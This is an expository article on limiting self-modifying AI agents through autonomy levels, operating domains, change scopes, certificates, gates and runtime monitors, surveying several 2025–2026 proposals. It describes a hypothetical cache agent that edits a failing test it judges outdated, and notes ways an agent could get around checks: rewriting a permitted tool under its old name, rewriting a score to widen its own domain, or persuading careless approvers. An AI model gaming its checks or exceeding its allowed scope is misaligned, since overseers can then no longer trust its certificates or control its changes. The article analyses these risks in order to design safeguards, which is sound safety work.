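# Bounding self-modifying AI systems with autonomy levels and operating domains

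## What self-modifying workflows, operating domains and assurance evidence are

A self-modifying workflow consists of an AI system and the process that maintains it, and it changes its own prompts, memory, tools, code, weights or update procedure. Most current examples are built around a large language model. Software around the model, usually called the harness, selects the model's input, runs the programs it calls and returns the results. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) call an agent self-evolving only if its own experience drives the change and the change persists into later work. An agent that writes itself a note and acts on it the next week has therefore modified itself, while one that only corrects an answer before sending it has not. "Self-improving" is narrower and refers to changes meant to raise a score.

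Anyone who deploys a self-modifying system has to decide how much it may change itself. One proposal borrows its vocabulary from automated driving. Under this proposal, the operator grants autonomy in levels, ties each level to stated operating conditions, and asks for evidence of safety before granting a level. Automated vehicles do not rewrite themselves, so the terms need some care when applied to systems that do.

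### An agent that maintains a cache

A web service keeps copies of recently requested pages in fast memory, called the cache, to avoid fetching them again from a slower database. When the cache fills up, a routine chooses an entry to discard, which engineers call eviction. A common rule is to discard the entry that has gone unused the longest. A poor rule lowers the hit rate, which is the share of requests the cache can answer, and so slows the service. A faulty routine can also show visitors outdated prices.

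Suppose a company has an AI agent maintain this routine. At first the agent only tunes a threshold, the number of minutes an entry must sit unused before the routine may discard it. Then traffic changes, no threshold works well any more, and the agent rewrites the routine. Later, one of its rewrites fails a test, and the agent judges the test out of date and changes it.

The story is an illustration, but cache eviction is also the worked example in *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026). *Defining AI-Native Systems* distinguishes who makes a decision in a computer system from who may change how it is made. Compiled code constantly decides which entries to evict. Tan calls permission to change the rule behind those decisions revision authority, and grades autonomy by how far that authority reaches. A neural network that picks every entry to evict has no revision authority if engineers install,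 retrain and replace it.

### What a workflow can change about itself

Settings are the easiest things to change. They are numbers and switches that existing code reads, such as the eviction threshold, and not a model's weights, which machine-learning papers often call "parameters". An engineer can undo a bad setting by restoring the old value.

An agent can also modify its prompts and memory. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that notices it keeps submitting untested patches and adds a rule to its own instructions that it must run the tests first. This counts as self-modification if the agent keeps the rule for later tasks, but not if the rule is a reminder for a single submission. Agents can write themselves new tools as well. The cache agent might write a program that replays last Friday's traffic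 against a candidate routine, and use that program from then on.

Changes to workflow structure affect the order of steps and the division of labour, for instance by adding a second model to review each patch. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an agent whose job is to edit the harness in which other agents work. It may produce a better prompt template, a more precise tool description, a new validator, a different permission rule or a new regression test (a test that something which used to work still works). An agent allowed to make all of these changes could change the rules meant to restrain it.

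The next level below structure is code, which includes the harness's own source and, in the running example, the eviction routine. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network, deeper still. It orders the targets from assets (memory, skills, tools and context) through architecture to model parameters. Deeper changes can influence more decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse. The paper's survey of emerging products finds that practical systems tend to make shallower changes, where people can inspect the asset or edit the harness. Tan places weights much nearer the surface, alongside thresholds and timeouts, but is referring to a small model that makes one kind of decision inside a larger system, while Zhou and colleagues mean the language model that drives the whole agent.

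The deepest layer is the procedure that proposes and accepts changes. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that revise this layer and then use the revised version. Their coding agent meets this definition in a variant that also trains its model on its own past attempts. A rule selects which attempts go into the training data, and another procedure adjusts that rule by counting failures. The agent replaces the counting procedure with a search over several candidate rules, and uses the search from then on. The criteria for accepting a change stay fixed throughout and come from outside the agent, a condition the cache agent violates when it edits the test.

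The boundaries in this ordering are not sharp. Tan points out that the line between a setting and code is a design convention. The same threshold is a setting if it sits in a configuration file and code if a programmer compiled it in, and a whole eviction policy can be written as a table that another program interprets. A company that lets its agent change "settings only" may therefore be allowing much more than it realizes.

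Researchers also disagree about where the system ends. Zhou and colleagues separate an agent from the programs it writes, so they count rewriting an eviction routine as ordinary programming, however clever the result. Tan assesses a system together with the loop that maintains it, which makes the routine part of the system that changes. Tan's wider definition is the useful one for people who depend on the web service, since a bad routine harms them wherever the boundary is drawn.

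### The driving levels and the operating domain

The model for staged autonomy is a standard known by its number, J3016, which the engineering association SAE International first issued in January 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), a revision that kept the original level names and numbers, sorts driving features by who does what:

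| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
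| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The fallback is the response when something breaks or the car is leaving the conditions it was built for. At Level 3, the system asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. At Level 4, the car brings itself to a "minimal risk condition" without needing anyone to respond, for example by switching on its hazard lights, moving to the shoulder and parking. It must be able to do this throughout its domain, so a car that can pull itself over only where there is a free shoulder remains at Level 3 under *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization published jointly in 2021.

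The last column of the table lists the operational design domain, or ODD, from which the broader term "operating domain" comes. An ODD is the set of conditions engineers designed a driving feature to work in. SAE International gives the example of a system that works only inside one military base, only below 25 miles per hour, or only in daylight. The 2014 edition relied more on "driving mode", a type of driving such as motorway merging or slow traffic jams. The 2016 revision used ODD instead in many of those cases because an ODD can also include location, weather and time of day.

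Level and domain are separate axes, but the standard combines them into one list for simplicity. "Level 4" alone therefore describes very little, since a valet-parking feature and a driverless city taxi can both be Level 4. A full description needs both the level and the domain. A level also records a design intention, not a measurement. The manufacturer determines both the level and the domain, and a driver who stops watching the road in a Level 1 car still has the role of driver. SAE International describes its levels as informative and attaches no requirements to them. J3016 does not require proof of safety before a manufacturer may claim Level 4 for a car. The proposals for AI systems add that requirement and rely mainly on it.

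### A limit on acting and a limit on changing

A self-modifying system's operating domain covers the tasks, data, tools, permissions and environment within which people have approved it to act. The cache agent's domain might be limited to the public pages of one product catalogue and up to 5,000 requests a second, with no access to customer accounts. Its change scope is the set of modifications it may make to itself without new approval. The agent might be allowed to change only the threshold, to any value between one and sixty minutes.

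An agent can have a narrow operating domain and a wide change scope, or the reverse. An agent that runs only on a test server without real visitors has a narrow domain, even if it may rewrite everything, including the tests. An agent that may adjust a single number on every server the company owns has a narrow change scope but a wide domain, and one bad number could slow down every site at once.

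A system can also breach these limits separately or together. A sale may push traffic past 5,000 requests a second, which takes the service out of its operating domain even though its code hasn't changed. The agent may also overstep its change scope by rewriting the eviction routine while the service is still well within its domain. Some changes breach both limits. A routine that starts to consult each visitor's purchase history needs data that the domain rules out. It also adds a new input to the eviction rule, which Tan classes as a change of design, a deeper change than a new implementation.

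The driving analogy tends to blur the distinction between operating domain and change scope. Tan likens the ODD to a human-owned boundary, made up of a system's purpose, its objective and the rules it may never violate, within which an agent may revise freely. People draw the boundary in both cases, but an ODD limits where a car may drive, while Tan's boundary limits what an agent may rewrite. J3016 has no term for change scope, and there was little need for one because a car on the road runs a frozen policy. As Tan also observes, revision happens in the manufacturer's loop of telemetry, retraining, simulation and over-the-air updates.

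### Forms of evidence and control

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns only safety. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the argument for a self-driving vehicle has to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developers cannot show this, they may have to narrow the conditions. These conditions make up the operating domain, which is part of the argument, so defining the domain vaguely makes the argument vague too.

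A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof about a system, valid only under its stated assumptions. Engineers might prove that the cache never holds more than 10,000 entries, provided that only two named functions write to it. If the agent later builds a tool that writes to the cache directly, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to the service.

Much evidence consists of scores, which are weaker than proof. Hit rate is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the quality the company wants. A routine can raise its hit rate by keeping pages that should have expired.

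A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. For the cache, it could be a rule that no rewrite goes live until it has passed a fixed set of tests. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that three processes generated candidate changes to agents and the gate admitted only two, although substantial fractions of the candidates met the target on a separate set of 56 audit tasks. One rejected candidate had an estimated gain of 0.1458 on tasks that the agent had previously failed. The required gain was 0.05, but the gate used the lower confidence bound of the estimate, which was 0.0378. Fresh runs later supported a real improvement on the audit tasks.

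That agent missed a useful change because of caution. The opposite mistake is admitting an unsafe change, and its probability is the gate's false-acceptance rate. The audit cannot provide that rate because it measured task success, not safety.

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a system's behaviour after a change has gone live. It can block that behaviour or switch to a fallback, which here means a simpler mode that engineers have already verified. In the web service, a small fixed program could measure response times and restore the old eviction routine whenever pages load too slowly. Tan argues that this caps the damage, because the service can do no worse than the old routine could. The argument holds only if the switch is quick and reversible and the new routine has not corrupted the stored data before the switch. The monitor must also measure the right things, since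 a check on response times will not catch stale prices.

### Version 1 and version 50

Suppose the company approves version 1 of the cache routine based on a proof, a test record and a safety case that cites both. The agent then makes 49 changes, and each passes the gate. The proof was about the text of version 1, and the test record shows how version 1 behaved on that month's traffic. If the agent altered a test at version 30, "passed all tests" has a different meaning from that version on.

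Pu and colleagues separate the claims that a developer might make at this point. The developer might claim that a particular update meets its requirements. Claiming that later versions that inherit the update still meet those requirements needs evidence from those versions. If the agent has also revised its update procedure, claiming that the new procedure yields better updates than the old one needs a controlled comparison between the two. Pu and colleagues warn that changing the procedure may also invalidate earlier verification results.

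Two questions remain open. The first is whether staged limits can keep an agent within its approved autonomy level, operating domain and change scope while it rewrites parts of itself. The second is how much of a guarantee about version 1 still applies to version 50.

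## Proposed autonomy levels and the evidence each requires

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and companies published several schemes for grading the autonomy of AI agents, all of them design proposals. A proposal can show that its levels are consistent with each other and that a reviewer could check a system's claimed level, but only using the levels can show that they keep a system safe. Most of the schemes grade what an agent may do without asking anyone, but Tan's grades what an agent may change, so it is the closest fit for a self-modifying workflow.

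### Grades of permission to change

Tan sorts the decisions in a computer system by when each becomes fixed. A design decision sets the system's parts, the interfaces between them, the objective, and the invariants, which are rules that no version may break. An implementation decision determines which program, among those that fit the design, is used. A policy decision determines which of the program's settings are used, and a runtime decision applies the policy once, for example to discard a particular page from a cache. Tan places the system's purpose, meaning what it is for and what counts as correct, above these four levels and reserves it for people.

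The levels follow from a hierarchy of decisions, each of which selects from the options that the decision above it created. A design D determines the set P_D of programs that fit it. Choosing a program p from that set determines the set Θ_p of policies the program can express, and choosing a policy θ from Θ_p determines what the system does in each situation. For example, an agent can tune an eviction program built around a single threshold to "discard after sixty minutes", but no amount of tuning will make it "keep popular products longer on Fridays".

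A decision is a runtime decision if it becomes fixed only at the moment of execution. It is a policy decision if it becomes fixed earlier and people can revise it without changing code. If it needs new code, it is an implementation decision when the interfaces, objective and invariants stay the same, and a design decision otherwise. Tan argues that these four categories cover every decision inside the system, once someone has settled what counts as code and what counts as data. Tan places two other choices outside the system, allocation (who or what makes each decision) and verification (whether to admit a proposed change). The test suite that every cache rewrite must pass is part of verification.

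Revision authority is permission to change how a decision is made. It applies only to the policy, program or design behind a runtime decision, because the decision itself is over as soon as the system makes it. Tan's ladder therefore has three grades, and a system's grade is the highest level that an AI may revise by itself. Authority over one level includes authority over the levels below it, because a new program needs initial settings and a new design needs a program.

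At the lowest grade, self-tuning, an AI changes settings while the program stays fixed. Tan places nearly every adaptive system built before coding agents at or below this grade. The typical failure at this grade is saturation, in which traffic drifts so far that no available setting works well. The cache agent keeps choosing the best available threshold while the hit rate falls, because it isn't authorized to evaluate whether a different kind of rule would now work better.

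A self-rewriting system may replace its program while keeping the same interfaces. For this grade, Tan requires an escalation detector, a procedure that detects when tuning has stopped working and signals that a rewrite is needed. Every rewrite must pass verification, which might include replaying recorded traffic, checking invariants and trying hostile inputs, and the system must keep a verified fallback that contains no AI. A self-architecting system may also revise the design, including the convention that separates settings from code.

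Each grade has a weak and a strong form. The AI can make the revision in both, but a person or a schedule starts it in the weak form, while the system's own detector starts it in the strong form. A company whose engineers ask an agent for a new eviction routine every quarter has a weak self-rewriting system. Tan thinks most of the practical value comes from moving to the strong form, because people still have to notice drift by hand. That move also removes a safeguard, because an engineer who requests a rewrite knows that one is coming. Tan lists the detector as something an attacker might target, because someone who can shape the traffic could trigger a rewrite and influence what the agent writes.

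### Certificates, and the trouble with redesign

Tan requires an auditable object, called a certificate, before a system can hold a grade. For self-tuning, the certificate is a log in which each entry records how the workload changed, which setting the agent replaced and what happened next. People who already monitor the service can review it. For self-rewriting, the certificate consists of the difference between the old and new code, the record of passed checks, the evidence that triggered the rewrite and the retained fallback, all of which an ordinary code review can cover.

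A self-architecting system has to supply a new design, a new verification procedure, and an argument that the procedure still protects the invariants. Suppose the cache agent merges the cache into the database, so that eviction is no longer a separate step. A test that calls the eviction routine can't run against this design. Someone has to write new tests, possibly the agent whose design they check, so a reviewer has to examine the tests as well as the code.

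Tan concludes that people must be able to audit the new procedure, which limits any redesign to what they can understand. Outside parties that depend on the old interfaces would also have to agree to new ones. For these reasons, Tan calls the grade aspirational and expects systems to reach it only within a negotiated boundary.

Tan's definition of this grade contains a tension. A self-architecting AI has authority over the design, including its invariants, subject only to a purpose that people own. Yet its certificate must show that the invariants survived, which makes sense only if people keep control of the invariants too. The top grade therefore needs the same condition that Tan sets for an "AI-native" system, where people must control the invariants. An AI-native system must also have the strong form of self-rewriting and an AI that decides which component makes each decision below the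 design level.

The ladder also has no level for an agent that changes only its tests, as the cache agent did. Because the four levels don't cover verification, an agent authorized only to rewrite itself could weaken its own certificate by editing the tests that support it. An operator who adopted the ladder would have to explicitly bar the agent from editing those tests.

Tan reports no experiment with the ladder. The certificates are plausible because they resemble records that engineers already keep, but a record of passed checks is only as informative as the checks. Each certificate for self-rewriting covers only one change, so forty-nine of them would document how version 1 became version 50 without showing that the changes are safe together.

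### Grades of permission to act

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They name five levels after the user's role, and illustrate them with one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- An operator plans the work, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises documents on demand.
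- A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them.
- A consultant comments on the agent's plan and findings but cannot edit its output directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or consent to a consequential step.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The model, tools and computer are the same in all five cases. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They also allow the user to be another AI agent, so a system at the "approver" level may have no person approving its actions. For human approvers, they name careless approval as an open problem and suggest that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to accept riskier actions.

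They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument, modelled on a safety case, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate, which would hold for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these can void the certificate, and the developer would then apply again, perhaps through a faster procedure for minor updates.

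This rule is demanding for a self-modifying workflow, which readily changes its own prompts and tools. An agent that edits its instructions twice a day could need two renewals a day. To avoid that, a certifier would have to approve a range of changes in advance, in effect certifying a change scope. Feng and colleagues do not specify which updates would count as minor.

Another problem is that assisted evaluation, the test Feng and colleagues suggest, seems to measure the capability that the five levels are meant to set aside. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent misses a chosen success threshold, the evaluator repeats the run with more and more help, and the least help that suffices determines the level. A more capable model would need less help and so receive a higher level, even if its developers had designed it to consult the user at every step. Feng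 and colleagues offer the test as a sketch and report no results.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), rates what an agent can do separately from what it may do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1, roughly a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run whole operations. This rating caps the agent's permission level, which runs from A1 to A5, and the company's existing risk questionnaires help reviewers decide the level. At A2 the agent may only recommend. At A3 it may act under supervision, with approval, reversibility or some other mitigation. At A4 people set goals and constraints but no longer watch the steps, and at A5 they set policy. If the risk is unacceptable at one level, reviewers consider a lower one, and a system too risky even for A1 goes back for redesign.

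Two deployed systems show how the framework is meant to be used. One can find, diagnose and repair gaps in drilling data, so it is rated C4. The company permits only A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data pipelines. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but permitted only A2, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and engineers cannot pull a wrongly sized piece of equipment back out of the well to correct it. The two cases show that a company could apply the distinction and explain its choices. Zheng and colleagues also present them as demonstrating that the framework manages risk effectively, but they give no accident rates, error counts or comparison with other ways of assigning permission, and they leave evaluation of the framework to future work.

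Zheng and colleagues also note that a company can raise or lower permission without reassessing capability. This is convenient while capability stays the same, but if an agent writes itself a new planning tool, its old C3 rating may no longer describe it, and the cap on its permission would then be out of date. They suggest that organisations concerned with self-improvement might add capability levels, but more levels would not help unless an agent's changes to itself also triggered a new assessment.

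### Contracts and evidence gates

An agent that repairs computer networks can cut off thousands of users with one wrong command. Network engineers already check changes before applying them, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, builds on that practice. It describes four levels of authority, each with a five-part contract: the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must collect, the gates it cannot bypass, the duties for rollout, rollback and audit, and the budgets for cost, time and risk.

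If a web service slows down after a routine software update, an agent at the lowest level finds recent changes and relevant measurements. At the next level, it runs diagnostic queries and ranks possible causes, still without altering anything. A "planner-executor" may draft a change and, after independent checks and with a rollback plan ready, apply it through a limited set of approved tools. At the highest level, closed-loop operation, the agent may continuously detect problems, repair them and verify the repairs within a narrow set of actions.

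An auditor can check compliance from the record of the agent's tool calls. The record must contain the required evidence and show that the agent stayed within its budgets, that every executed change passed its gate, and that the rollout, rollback and audit duties were carried out. The risk budget limits the probability that an action violates a policy or invariant to at most ε. Bilal and colleagues note that this probability cannot be obtained directly from the language model. A tester has to estimate it over a stated range of incidents, using a separate judge of what counts as a violation. Even a sound gate protects only the properties in its model of the network, and does not protect against stale evidence or equipment that fails to carry out a command.

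The contract partly covers self-modification. Bilal and colleagues' procedure refuses any tool that is not on the permitted list, which would stop an agent from using a tool it had just written. The agent could still get around this by rewriting a permitted tool under its old name, unless the list tracks versions, as they recommend for operational tools generally.

Bilal and colleagues call the contracts a proposed template. Their survey found little evidence for the higher autonomy levels, and the strongest evidence was for agents that could do the least harm. Of the 13 operational systems they reviewed, one was a read-only assistant, seven were diagnostic and five could propose or carry out limited changes. None of the 13 studies evaluated the whole chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

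*Soei* (2026), a proposal by Khan and K S of Intel for recording the work of coding agents, defines five autonomy levels for each class of task and sets numerical thresholds for some of its gates. At L0 the agent only suggests code, and at L1 it edits files with human approval. At L2 it may return finished work without approval of each step, provided that every claim of completion either has a check behind it or carries a warning. At L3 several agents may build on one another's work, and the proposed gate requires evidence for at least 95% of completion claims. At L4 agents may merge and deploy code, which requires signed records of origin and automatic revocation if performance gets worse.

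Khan and K S measured how far current practice is from those gates, using 45 sessions that one developer had with one coding product. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark, so only 42.2% were checked, well short of 95%. The count misses any testing the developer did outside the agent, and one person's habits cannot represent the profession, but the result shows how a gate could use records that agents already keep.

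The prototype cannot yet operate such a gate. It detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as evidence of completion. Khan and K S have no component that enforces a level and no standard tasks for certifying an agent. Their roadmap places the present system at L1. The sessions therefore support the case for better evidence, but the promotion and demotion rules have not been tried.

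### Open-ended self-improvement as a level

Only one of these action-based schemes has a separate level for self-modification. In *ARYA*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe an AI platform made by their company, ARYA Labs. Its levels run from A1, where people carry out every action, to A6, "Open-Ended Self Improvement". At A6 the system may modify its own architecture, algorithms and parameters, and people act as auditors. A separate program, the Safety Kernel, must sign every operation that changes the system's state, and Dobrin and Chmiel say that nothing in the platform can disable the kernel.

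Each proposed improvement goes through static analysis, formal verification, authorisation by the kernel, a trial run in isolation and regression tests. The formal verification uses Z3, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. An engineer can write a formula whose solutions are runs of a program that break a stated rule. If the formula has no solution, the rule holds for the program as the formula describes it. A reader therefore needs to know both the rule and the formula to judge what the verification established.

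Dobrin and Chmiel supply neither. Their evidence is that half of the Z3 checks finished within 2.11 milliseconds and 99% within 3.39 milliseconds, and that the kernel blocked all 40 attempts to bypass it. We can't tell from the speed of the checks what Z3 checked, because a trivial formula is also quick to solve. The 40 attempts tested whether the kernel could be bypassed, not whether the changes it authorised were safe. Even if they had been a random sample of possible attacks, 40 failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as about 7%. The white paper also reports a perfect score on an AI safety benchmark, but it includes no verified property, specification or proof for the self-improvement process.

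The engine can also improve its own safety validation. This again raises Tan's problem of a system that rewrites its own checker, and Dobrin and Chmiel answer that Z3 also verifies changes to the pipeline. An unchangeable kernel would help if it enforced the original safety requirements on every new version. If it only signs whatever a revised validation process has approved, an unsafe change could carry a genuine signature. Dobrin and Chmiel do not describe the kernel's decision rule in enough detail to tell which it does.

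### Gaining and losing a level

| Scheme | Grades actions or changes? | Defines an operating domain? | Evidence required | Can a level be lost? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Changes | Partly: human-owned purpose, objective and invariants | Tuning log, verified code change, or redesign with new checks | No rule given | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Actions | Yes: the certificate covers a stated environment | Autonomy case and outside tests | Yes, when the agent or environment changes | No |
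| Zheng and colleagues | Actions | Partly: reviewers consider the full operating setting | Capability rating and risk assessment | Yes, by the organisation's decision | Two deployments, no outcome data |
| Bilal and colleagues | Actions | Partly: permitted tools and actions | Tool record, passed gates, rollback plan | Stop rules end a task, not a grant of authority | No, a proposed template |
| Khan and K S | Actions | Partly: a class of tasks | Measured rates against thresholds | Yes, automatically | Recording only, on 45 sessions |
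| Dobrin and Chmiel | Actions, and changes at A6 | Partly: constraints for each industry | Claimed formal verification, trial runs and regression tests | Bounds on improvement shrink after incidents | Self-reported speed and bypass tests |

The two proposals' demotion rules take effect at different times. Under the *Soei* proposal, an agent drops a level when replayed tests or production data show that a measured rate has passed its threshold, for example after a model upgrade that leaves more work unchecked. Production data can reveal a problem only after the agent has begun to cause it. The kind of certificate that Feng and colleagues propose lapses as soon as the agent changes, before any harm, but it also lapses after harmless changes. An operator could combine the two by requiring renewal for deep changes and relying on measured rates for shallow ones. That would need a dependable way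 to tell the two kinds of change apart, and Tan's point about settings and code shows how easily the boundary between them can shift.

Dobrin and Chmiel let the bounds on self-improvement expand with the system's track record, but they don't state how much good behaviour each expansion requires. Promotion on past performance also has a related weakness, because earlier versions of the system produced the record. If the system has since replaced the component that made those versions reliable, the operator is trusting a system with a much shorter history.

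Demotion also leaves earlier changes in place. Suppose the company finds stale prices on its website and reduces the cache agent from self-rewriting to self-tuning. The agent can no longer write routines, but the faulty one is still running, and the agent will keep tuning it. The company also has to restore an earlier version, which requires knowing which one was sound. Removing permission to act works better in this respect, because an agent that may only recommend can no longer deploy anything by itself.

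### One level for many tasks

A single level can hide large differences between an agent's tasks. Tan assigns a whole system the highest level at which an AI may revise any part of it, so a service with one self-rewriting cache and a hundred hand-maintained components gets the same level as a service that rewrites everything. The level also doesn't show which component is dangerous. A bad rewrite of the payment code can charge customers twice, which is worse than the slow website that a bad rewrite of a cache can cause.

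The usual reply is to grant levels per task. Tan notes that autonomous telecommunications networks are already graded separately on execution, analysis, decision and intent. Khan and K S tie each level to a class of tasks, and Zheng and colleagues expect individual workflows in the oil-field system to move to higher levels as the checks for them mature. The cache agent could then rewrite the eviction routine but only suggest changes to payment code.

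Setting autonomy levels separately for each class of task requires more evidence. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of an agent's completion claims are backed by a check, a reviewer needs 59 claims in a row without a failure, assuming the claims are independent. Ten task classes would require 590 claims. The 322 to-do items in Khan and K S's study, split evenly among ten classes, would provide about 32 per class, which is too few even if every item had passed.

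Permissions can also combine to allow more than any one of them does alone. In the drilling-data system, Zheng and colleagues rate each component agent C3 but the whole system C4, because a supervisor agent links detection, diagnosis and repair to pursue one goal. They conclude that reviewers should assess the composed system. ExxonMobil held the system back because of this combined capability, which an operator would miss by grading only the parts.

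Separate grades for each task are harder to maintain when an agent can modify itself. If one language model handles both the cache and the payment code, a change to its weights or shared instructions affects both tasks, even the one where the agent has no permission to change anything. The operator would have to renew the evidence for each task that depends on the altered component, or give each task its own components and prevent the agent from merging them.

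## Specifying an operating domain and keeping an agent inside it

An engineer can describe where a self-driving car may operate with a map, a speed limit and weather conditions, but a software agent's domain has no comparable physical markers. The cache agent might reach the public product catalogue and the customer accounts over the same network, with the same kind of command, so only its permissions separate the two. Someone therefore has to write the boundary down, and a mechanism other than the agent has to enforce it.

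### Writing a domain for software

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposes extending the operational design domain from driving to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model as such, because it has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators solve a similar problem by approving a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Khlaaf's domain has five headings, which an assessor works through to look for hazards: the application, the people involved, the assets at stake, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the "vector", the part of the system through which harm can arise.

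This helps find hazards but doesn't list what the software must refuse to do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft connected with the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, includes such a list. Each profile covers one deployed agent and states its autonomy tier, operating domain, permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. The domain part names the use case, data, scope of operations, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure.

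One of their examples is a coding agent at a financial institution. It may read code, run tests and open a pull request, a proposed change that a person accepts or rejects. It may not merge or deploy code, read secrets, or alter the build pipeline or the rules that protect the main copy of the code. The bans on altering the pipeline and those rules limit what the agent can change about its own controls, so this profile contains part of a change scope as well as an operating domain.

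A fuller domain for the cache agent might look like this:

| Element | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing which pages to discard | Editing pages or setting prices |
| Data | Public catalogue pages | Customer accounts, purchase history |
| Tools and permissions | Reading traffic logs, replacing the eviction routine | Writing to the database, editing tests, granting access |
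| Users | Visitors to the public site | Staff and payment partners |
| Load | Up to 5,000 requests a second | Anything above that |
| Cost of failure | A few minutes of slow pages | Wrong charges, lost records |

Access rights can enforce the rows on data and tools, because the server rejects any command that the agent's account is not permitted to run. A counter can check the load. No program can check the row on the consequences of failure while the service runs, so the engineers have to argue that it follows from the other rows.

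Instructions to the agent are a poor substitute for access rights. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, point out that prompts are not enforceable constraints, and an agent that may edit its own prompt could delete the instruction anyway. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that platforms on which employees build many agents should make forbidden actions impossible in software, not just against policy. They also warn that policy and configuration can differ, for instance when a policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credential allows writing.

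Tools that an agent writes for itself are harder to accommodate. As Hsu and colleagues note, published designs for safe deployment assume that someone has listed the agent's tools in advance and that the agent cannot gain access to new ones while running. An operator who lets an agent write tools has to limit what any tool could reach, for example by running them all under one restricted account.

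### Combinations, timing and frequency

The same action can be safe on Monday and harmful during a migration on Tuesday. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, allow for this in a proposal for agents that defend computer networks. They define the domain as a set of permitted combinations:

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A stands for asset classes, T for time windows, D for data sensitivity levels and P for defensive responses. Four asset classes, three time windows, three sensitivity levels and five responses would give 180 combinations, and the operator would permit some of them. In the worked example, the agent may isolate a test machine but may not revoke credentials across the whole organisation. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent can only give advice.

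A rule can also widen the domain temporarily. For example, strong signs of ransomware, together with a recent check that the system is intact, might allow the agent to isolate a production machine that is normally off limits. The inputs to such a rule are then part of the boundary. If the agent calculates the severity score the rule uses, it could widen its domain by rewriting the scoring code, without changing the specification.

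Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent sees files being renamed in bulk on a server, suspects ransomware and disconnects the server. The renaming was an approved migration, and disconnecting the server takes down a customer-facing service. In their audit, the logs are complete, a person could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback works. The agent fails the audit only on its operating domain, which did not encode the migration. The case includes no measurements from a real security team, but it illustrates how a domain can fail because nobody thought to include a relevant condition.

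Even a complete list of conditions leaves out how often each occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that correctly recognises 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses the opposite mix measures 86%. The actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, gives 90.7%, and all three mixes lie inside the same domain. A test result for the cache routine likewise needs a stated mix of traffic, because hit rates can differ greatly between ordinary weekdays and sale days even when both stay under 5,000 requests a second.

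### Deriving a domain from data

Where experts cannot list the conditions, engineers can try to reconstruct them from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, at the German Aerospace Center, treat each recorded condition as a point in a space whose axes might be altitude, speed and distance. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. They combine the values of these functions at a new condition x into one score:

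α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Two records that each contribute 0.5 give a score of 0.75. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using held-back records. If engineers have also recorded conditions that must stay outside the domain, the method narrows the most influential functions until the scores at those conditions are low enough.

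Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which they already knew the intended domain. More than 99% of the test conditions in the reconstructed domains were also in the intended domain. But at the calibrated threshold, the reconstructions included only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one. The threshold was supposed to exclude at most 10% of valid conditions, but that limit applies only to conditions distributed like those in the records, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the intended domain.

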